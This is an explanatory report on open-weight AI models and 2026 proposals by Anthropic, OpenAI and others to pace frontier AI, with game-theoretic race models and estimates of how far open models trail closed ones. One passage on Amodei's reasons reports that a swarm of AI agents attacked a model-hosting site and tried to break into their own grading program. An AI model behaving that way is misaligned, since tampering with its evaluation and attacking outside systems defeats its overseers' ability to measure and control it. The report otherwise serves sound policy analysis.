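# Open-weight AI models and agreements to slow frontier AI

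## Open-weight models and the proposals to slow frontier AI

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. The developer may or may not also release the training data and code. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, consists almost entirely of weights, plus a fairly short program that combines them with the user's text. Training takes an enormous amount of computing, but afterward anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

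The strongest models of 2026 are closed. Anthropic, OpenAI and other closed labs keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the lab's servers and receive answers. During 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI came out in favour of slowing work on the most capable models, known as frontier models. Other developers, most of them Chinese, kept publishing open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by some months. How much a slowdown among closed labs could achieve depends on what these published models can do, who can afford to run them, and whether any rule applies to their developers.

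### What a downloader has that an API customer lacks

A lab that rents out a model through an API receives every request, can refuse any of them, and can end the service when it chooses or when a government orders it to. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with US export controls before restoring access.

Someone who downloads a model's weights needs nothing further from the developer. They can run the model on their own machines, where nobody else sees what they use it for. They can train it further on data of their choosing, which can add a skill but can also make it stop refusing dangerous requests. Where the licence allows, they can host it for paying users on hardware they own or rent. They can also keep it indefinitely, because taking the files off the developer's website only prevents new downloads.

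Open-weight models are much less open than open-source ones. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay, who directs the institute, calls the usual practice "open distribution", since a downloader cannot see how the developer built the model or what text it learned from. The institute's own standard is the top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires the code, the tools and the training data, or at least an auditable account of the data. The difference matters a lot for science but less for a slowdown. Researchers cannot study how training data shaped a model without knowing what the data were, but the weights alone are enough to run, adapt and copy a model at its current level of capability. The data and code would mainly help someone build its successor.

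Six developers make the main open-weight flagships of late 2026.

| Developer | Country | Flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen series, including Qwen3.8-Max |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral Large 4 |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo |

Model size usually means total parameters, which are all the weights a host must store. Stanford HAI puts Qwen3.8-Max at 2.4 trillion, but gives both 2.8 trillion and 2.4 trillion for Kimi K3 in the same sentence. The lower number was most likely copied by mistake from the Qwen figure, which follows a few words later, so 2.8 trillion is the better figure, though it comes from a secondary source. At either size, Kimi K3 is far too big for an ordinary computer, even if it uses the mixture-of-experts design common among large open-weight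 models, in which only a small part of the model processes any one piece of text.

### How the proposals arose

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. *Pacing the Frontier* argues that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, capabilities may grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and no company or country wants to slow down alone. The signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for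 deliberately setting the pace of AI development. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder noted, and they disagreed among themselves about what the tools should be.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction first build AI above a stated level of capability. Anyone who wants to pace the frontier must therefore choose a capability level, a date and a jurisdiction. Open-weight models complicate the choice of jurisdiction because weights cross borders as easily as any other file.

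The letter's request became a plan on 12 September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a website that distributes AI models, and had tried to break into the program that graded their performance. He proposed three steps:

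1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that somebody can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

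Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, provided that developers spent it on alignment, which means making models behave as intended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that development should be paced, though both men deny wanting to stop it. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman accepted that pacing means going more slowly than OpenAI could, and said that labs need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before they begin.

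On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible US law based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. It also listed what Anthropic had already done on its own. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement a few hours later.

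A restraint agreement is a voluntary or legal arrangement in which developers delay or limit the training, release or internal use of stronger models, or accept safety conditions on them. The proposed measures fall into these four categories.

### Restraint on training

A restraint on training delays the development of a stronger model or sets conditions on it. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the delay is at least six weeks, that no incident prompted it, and that the company will extend it if security and safety work has not advanced enough by January. Smaller research projects continue, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*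 (2026) reports that Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the old date and the new one. The post also notes that Anthropic had already told investors it had delayed a pretraining run by more than a month, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October before listing its shares. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real, even if its exact length is open to doubt.

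OpenAI has also taken voluntary steps. In its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Before major runs of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, OpenAI now also writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the run is safe to start.

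Binding limits on training exist only as proposals. Amodei's fifth principle would let a regulator block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of capability without matching safeguards. UA.News reports that he prefers this to a cap on the computing power that companies devote to stronger models. Altman and Brockman also want thresholds, as well as limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Those limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

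OpenAI would measure capability largely by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or part of one). A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the average uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The score depends on the test text and on how the model splits it into tokens. Pachocki concedes that labs calculate it differently, which is a serious weakness in a measure meant to bind several of them. OpenAI also does not specify what role a government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

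### Restraint on release

A developer can withhold a model it has already built from the public, or give only some customers access. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to Amodei, and Reuters reported on 30 November that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Tech Trenches describes the pause as a hold on only some newer models until the classifiers that detect misuse improve, and notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November.

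The US government has also forced developers to hold back releases. In addition to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, Fortune reported, after officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had led to the action against Anthropic. By August, according to Stanford HAI, the administration required advance notice of new model releases. These interventions worked because each developer controlled the servers its model ran on. Amodei's second principle, which remains a proposal, would give the government wider power. Government bodies or government-approved auditors would test frontier models, and the authorities could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to society was unacceptable.

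### Restraint on using new models for AI research

A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to develop the next one, so Amodei proposes a waiting period. Anthropic is trying out a rule under which, for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work once it has judged the model safe for internal use. The wait gives human researchers time to examine the model before the company uses it to develop a successor. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days for any substantially stronger model, which the responsible agency could extend, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

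The 14-day rule would probably delay each generation of models by less than a week. Reuters reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If that help exactly doubles the pace, two weeks of research without any AI would accomplish what normally takes one week, a loss of seven days. The true loss should be smaller because researchers may go on using the previous model. By the same calculation, a rule of 60 to 90 days would cause a delay of at most 30 to 45 days. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, so the present rule is little more than a trial of the mechanism. It is voluntary, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

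### Common safety conditions

Conditions of this kind govern how developers work and leave the timetable alone. The broadest set is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary accord between President Trump and six AI firms. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out four layers of oversight:

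- The company monitors its models in training and in use, especially for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and for unintended access to technical systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring and controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and sees that the company fixes what they reveal.

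The Accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method. CNA (2026) reported that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then. A signatory could satisfy all four layers and still train new models as fast as its hardware allows.

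Outside evaluators already work inside Anthropic under a commitment the company made, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, welcomes both but says the labs have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect intellectual property. Amodei's proposed legislation would make embedded evaluators mandatory. It would also require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it, and to disclose serious incidents. States could set stricter rules in most areas, and a company that complied could still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

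All of this would apply to companies at or near the frontier. The Accord binds only the companies that signed it, and those at the December meeting were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta and Nvidia had joined an open letter in the summer against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, Mistral and Amazon, which make the flagships in the table above, were not at the meeting, and the Accord does not bind them.

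## How a developer outside an agreement weakens it

The companies that signed the Accord already find it hard to slow down together. Each may prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma and notes that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* blame it on "intense competitive pressure".

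### Two labs and an outsider

The table gives made-up payoffs for two labs, A and B. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed. An agreement that both can check and enforce would move them to that better outcome.

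Now suppose that a developer outside the agreement races no matter what the labs do. A lab that slows loses ground to this outsider, which lowers its payoff by k points, while a lab that races keeps its lead and loses nothing. If both labs slow, each now gets 3 − k points. If k is less than 1, the agreement is still worth having. If k is more than 1, both labs would rather race together than slow together, and inspections cannot help because neither lab wants the agreement any more. The value of k is larger when the outsider is closer behind the labs and can take more of their customers.

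Cooperation is easier for some kinds of restraint. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI models into game-theoretic scenarios, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the other does too. Swapping the 3s and 4s in the table produces a stag hunt, and two labs that trust each other can then slow down without enforcement. An outsider can undo this as well. If k is 1.5, each lab gets 2.5 when both slow down, which is less than the 3 it gets by racing alone but more than the 2 it gets when both race, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

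A single table also doesn't show that the gains from racing come early and the losses come late. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a repeated game that lasts nine rounds on average. In each round, safe development moves a company forward by 1 and unsafe development by 1.5. A company gains more in every round by choosing the unsafe option. It risks losing everything it has gained only at the end of the game, and the chance of that depends on how often it chose the unsafe option.

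The reckless company alone pays for its risks in that game, whereas an AI disaster could hurt its rivals too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when such a shared danger would lead two profit-seeking firms to slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster can strike that ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. What the firms do depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level:

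- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the two firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

In one worked example, a leader with a small head start faces a rival that never slows. The example sets α to 2, β to 1 and g to ½, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and it sets the hazard to 0.9. If the leader races at once, it earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit flow. If it keeps to a safe pace until the rival catches up, and only then races, it earns 0.3396. Slowing alone costs the leader about 1.5 per cent of its expected profit, a small loss but enough to make a profit-maximising firm race.

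An outsider resembles that rival, except that it starts further behind. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, and only the most capable AI creates danger in it, so an outsider that trailed both labs would add no danger. The model leaves out a large part of the worry about open weights, that a somewhat weaker AI system without safeguards could do harm if many people had it.

### More competitors and better information

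An older model allows for any number of competitors. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams racing to build the first powerful AI, under these assumptions:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
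- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e, between 0 and 1, measures the enmity between teams.

A high μ means that skill decides the race, while a low μ means that a team can win by cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the winner's AI works with probability s and the team values its own success e more than a rival's. But in the 1/n of cases the team would have won anyway, its AI is now ε less likely to work, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

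If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. It takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to skip precautions and overtake it.

Setting e = 1 and μ = 2 in their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

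| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 33% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% |

A third team makes the race more dangerous in every row. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners, and the top two are likely to be closer together. An extra team does not add to the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability (with e = 1, once μ passes about 5), because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. Halving the enmity between teams, e, lowers the three-team risks to 0, 25 and 32 per cent.

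Surprisingly, the table also shows that knowing more makes the race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models for a while, so they recommend disclosure through embedded evaluators. The two analyses differ in what a team can do with the information. Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other over time, and each can threaten to resume racing if the other does. An agreement with inspectors looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's setup. An open-weight release discloses an outsider's capability very fully, since anyone can test the model, but the threat to resume racing has little effect on a developer that never slowed down.

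The percentages are best read as showing only the direction of the effect. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity and that each team's capability is drawn independently, whereas real outsiders learn from the leaders. They also assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. They acknowledge that the model could be refined in several ways, including by adding uncertain information and a race that unfolds over time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a weakness in much later work, which assumes two identical players even though the real race may also involve private companies and smaller states.

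### Delays measured against the lag

How much an outside developer weakens an agreement in practice depends on the kind of restraint and on the lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it.

An outsider's effect is easiest to calculate for restraint on release. Suppose a lab could release a model today but waits d days, and an outsider will publish an equally capable model in L days whatever the lab does. The capability then stays unavailable to the public for d or L days, whichever is shorter.

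HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports a comparison by Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1 on the day Kimi's weights came out, a lag of 64 days. With that lag, a 90-day delay keeps the capability from the public for only 64 days, and for the last 26 the lab withholds something that anyone can download. The UK's AI Security Institute found a longer lag of four to seven months for earlier Chinese models, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. If the lag is seven months, the delay keeps the capability from the public for all 90 days, and the open-weight match appears about four months after the lab's own release.

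Both figures describe general ability, but a lab usually delays a release because of one dangerous skill. Mythos had alarmed officials because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Kimi K3 later scored close to the frontier on popular benchmarks, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the model's cyber abilities lagged far behind in a British test. For a delay meant to prevent hacking, L should be the lag in hacking ability, which may be much longer than the lag in general ability.

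Published lags also count from the closed model's public release, which may come long after the lab finished the model. An open-weight model that matched Mythos 64 days after its June release would have trailed the version Anthropic had in February by about six months. Open-weight models therefore trail the best unreleased models by the published lag plus the time labs hold their models back. The formula is also too pessimistic if outsiders learn from the models that labs release, because they would slow down when the labs do.

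Restraint on training differs because it uses up the lab's lead. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the strongest open-weight model and matched the level Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, according to HeadTopics. If Anthropic's pretraining delay pushes back its next release by the full 42 days and the outsider keeps its pace, the 93-day lead shrinks to 51. A second delay of the same length would leave 9 days, and a third would put the lab 33 days behind. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where everyone knows every capability, a leader whose lead is too small for full safety takes precautions in proportion to that lead. Such a leader's safety would fall by 45 per cent if its lead fell from 93 days to 51.

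Amodei hopes to gain much more time, a year or two. A one-year delay would turn a 93-day lead into a 272-day deficit. Amodei thinks American models are usually no more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*, so even on his estimate a year could use up the whole lead. This assumes that the outsider would keep up its full speed with nobody ahead of it to learn from, which is far from certain. Until an outsider overtakes the leading labs, a training delay that they all observe still serves its main purpose, because nobody yet has the stronger model.

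The proposed wait before a lab uses a new model for AI research is close in length to the shortest lag between a model's public release and an open-weight match, which is 64 days. A 60-day wait is slightly shorter than that and a 90-day wait is 26 days longer, but both are well below the average lag of four months that Epoch AI has measured since January 2026. The wait also starts earlier than the lag, because it begins when training ends. If a lab spends at least 26 days testing a model before release, even a 90-day wait would be over by the time an open-weight match appeared.

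By the earlier calculation, a 90-day wait shortens a lab's lead by at most 45 days. A lab with a 64-day lead could stay ahead through one such wait but not through a second for the next generation, unless it regained ground in between. A developer outside the agreement can use its own new model for research immediately. The legal wait would apply only to companies at the frontier, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so a developer some months behind might not have to wait even within the United States.

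Open-weight models weaken an agreement on common safety conditions because someone a closed lab turns away can download one and train it to comply. The lab's safeguards then protect only against misuse of abilities that the best open-weight model lacks. That protection is still useful, since the newest abilities may be the most dangerous.

An open-weight release can also weaken safety conditions before it matches the frontier, by giving people an argument against them. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* reports that Wharton professor Ethan Mollick said such models could make the government question whether to slow Anthropic and OpenAI with pre-release reviews. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said Kimi K3 showed that the United States could not risk slowing AI with excessive regulation, according to NDTV. In thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz complains that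 people use each strong Chinese release to call for American labs to drop their precautions. The argument has some force where an open-weight model already has the ability that a safeguard is meant to block, but very little where the model is far behind, as Kimi K3 was in hacking.

### Open, closed and secret outsiders

Much of this damage would occur even if the developer kept its weights closed. Any developer that keeps racing shrinks the leaders' lead and can use its models to build better ones. A closed company that refused to sign would do both, and would also compete for customers. But because its models would run only on its own servers, it could withdraw them if it later joined the agreement or if its government ordered it to.

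A secret developer outside the agreement, such as a military programme that releases nothing, is dangerous because it can build a lead before anyone notices, even though it gives the public no new capability and takes no customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that secretly races while its rival keeps a safe pace gains (1 − g) units of capability on the rival per unit of time, where g is the safe pace as a fraction of full speed. If g is ½, six months of undetected racing produces a lead equal to three months of work at full speed. Labs could also become unwilling to slow down if they merely suspect that such a programme exists.

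An open-weight developer is much easier to monitor, because anyone can download and test its models. Unlike a closed developer, however, it cannot withdraw a model after release. If Moonshot signed an agreement tomorrow and released nothing further, every existing copy of Kimi K3 would still work. Axios reports that some in Washington and at US labs fear open-weight models push advanced capabilities beyond any single company's or government's control.

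Once a model's weights are published, no one can negotiate with everyone who holds a copy, because nobody knows who they all are. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that an agreement is easier to enforce when there are few labs, since they can identify possible partners and observe violations, though each deal is still costly to set up and verify. Publishing weights gives a model's capabilities to far more parties than any agreement could include. Many of them will be abroad, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom but is hard to apply beyond a state's borders.

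Open releases can also help new outsiders get started. A company that builds on Kimi K3 can skip pretraining, at least for its first model. The Decoder reports that Moonshot published parts of its infrastructure along with the weights, including software for running the model efficiently on its chips and tools for running AI agents at scale. A closed or secret outsider might gain as much ground on the leaders, but it would not give everyone else a model to build on.

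Publishing a model's weights makes its level of capability permanently available to the public. But the model does not improve by itself, so it puts no further pressure on a training delay unless somebody uses it to build something stronger. An agreement that persuaded open-weight developers to stop publishing would therefore still be useful, even though it could not recall the models already released.

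### What restraint can still achieve

A lab can stay ahead of open-weight models if its delay is shorter than their lag. If it delays only release, it can keep training, and its lead in what it can build does not shrink. If it delays training, it loses some of its lead but stays ahead. Amodei estimates the lead at six to 12 months, so Anthropic's six-week delay equals about 12 to 23 per cent of it. Amodei concludes that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei estimates.

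A lab may care more, though, about its lead over other closed labs, which is shorter than its lead over open-weight developers. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing that the Mythos delay probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Waiting can lose a lab much of its lead over closed rivals when no open-weight developer threatens it, so the closed labs have a reason to agree among themselves even if no outsider joins.

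If the danger is high enough, slowing down can make sense even when a rival never does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, once the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, a leader whose capabilities are level with safety benefits from briefly pausing its race, because the safe interval is worth more to it than the ground it loses. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and the result would be stronger if they also counted the harm to others. Labs and governments may disagree about whether the real hazard is that high.

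Governments can also try to lengthen the lag, which would allow longer delays. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model. Preventing theft is especially important because a thief who published stolen weights would reduce the lag for that model to almost nothing.

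The value of a short delay depends on how the lab uses it. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and is moving more than 100 others. The company has also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Some of this work will outlast the six weeks. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that in June the company described a pause that would require the other leading labs to take part and show that they had slowed. By November it was willing to delay a training run on its own, though for a short enough time to keep most of its estimated lead over Chinese developers.

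## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about two months to a year. They differ mainly because they are based on tests of different abilities and different ways of counting time.

### How to calculate a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using the Progress Index, a general score from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, the lag is the number of days from the release of the first closed model that reached the same score to the release of the open model's weights. The company's better-known Intelligence Index uses different tests in each version, so it is poorly suited to comparisons over several years.

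Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag runs from 1 September 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 became the first closed model to reach Kimi's score of 337, to 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. It grows by a day every day until a better one comes out, and then it drops. A lag measured on release day is therefore usually shorter than an average over several months. Amazon Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached in June, so it was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

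A lag of 64 days doesn't mean that K3.1 Pro is as good as Fable 5.1, because Raschka's method measures the lag from the first closed model that matched or exceeded the open model's score, and that closed model may have scored much higher. For example, Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. It beat GPT-5 (150.0), which was then 256 days old, but scored below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was 153 days old. Raschka's method would put K2.6 about five months behind, although the model it had overtaken was more than eight months old.

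Scores are also uncertain, which Epoch AI allowed for when it estimated the lag. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the closed leader was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. The average lag was four months under this rule, and six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher. The stricter rule is nearly the same as Raschka's, so six months is the better figure to compare with his.

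### Estimates side by side

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro two kinds of hacking test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. The other used cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish on its own. The range AISI describes in most detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

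Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index that measures only hacking ability. In October, the leading open-weight model on that index was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla estimated that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models took 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months, to gain this advantage, so open-weight models trail by about 4.4 months. If a closed model can do 12-hour tasks, an open-weight model with this lag can do tasks of about seven hours.

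*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), applied the same method as Raschka to the Intelligence Index in June. Amodei estimates that American models are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but he is comparing countries rather than open and closed models, and he can also see models that Anthropic hasn't released. In an essay on the US and China in 2028, Anthropic described Chinese labs as "not far behind" on model intelligence.

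The longest recent press estimate is a projection of nine months. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the lag as three to six months and suggested that it could grow to nine if restrictions on chips and output distillation slowed Chinese developers.

| Source | Date (2026) | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December | Progress Index v1 | K3.1 Pro: 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December; Ergo: 175 days at release |
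| yaroslavvb | 17 June | Intelligence Index v4.1 | GLM-5.2: 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May | ECI, average over all days | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Barry | 16 October | Hacking version of the ECI | GLM-5.3: 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | July | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2: 4 months; V4 Pro: 5 months |
| AISI | July | Cyber ranges | GLM-5.2: just under 7 months; V4 Pro: over 7 months |
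| Mozilla | September | Task length, from METR data | 4.4 months |
| Amodei | November | American and Chinese models | 6 to 12 months |
| Tom's Hardware | November | Projection | Up to 9 months |

AISI summarises its results as a lag of four to seven months, which fits GLM-5.2 but not V4 Pro. On the main cyber range, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking.

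Barry measured only hacking and compared GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, though Tom's Hardware describes the result as a gap in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The result doesn't show that the lag in general ability has grown from the four months Epoch found earlier.

### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on general benchmarks, four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks and almost seven months behind on the ranges, where a model has to keep a long attack going. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few, and because a model may stall for lack of either hacking skill or persistence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly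 less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Developers also choose which results to publish. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can work out how to exploit real vulnerabilities, so the CyberGym result alone would suggest that there was no lag.

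Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Epoch AI thinks their developers may tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks, in which case the real lag is longer than its four-month average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of whether a model can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. Few developers are likely to have trained for this task. But the test has only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture, so it is weak evidence about general ability.

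Raschka and Epoch also leave out models that closed labs have not released, so the actual lags are longer than the ones they report. The lag can also depend on which date is used for the open-weight model. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July but planned to publish its weights only at the end of the month, so using the announcement date would make the lag about two weeks shorter.

None of the lags accounts for price, which generally favours open-weight models. At list prices, a 100-million-token run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. One Opus run therefore costs as much as about 70 V4 Pro runs. Repeated runs would help with tasks V4 Pro sometimes solves, but probably not with a step it never gets past.

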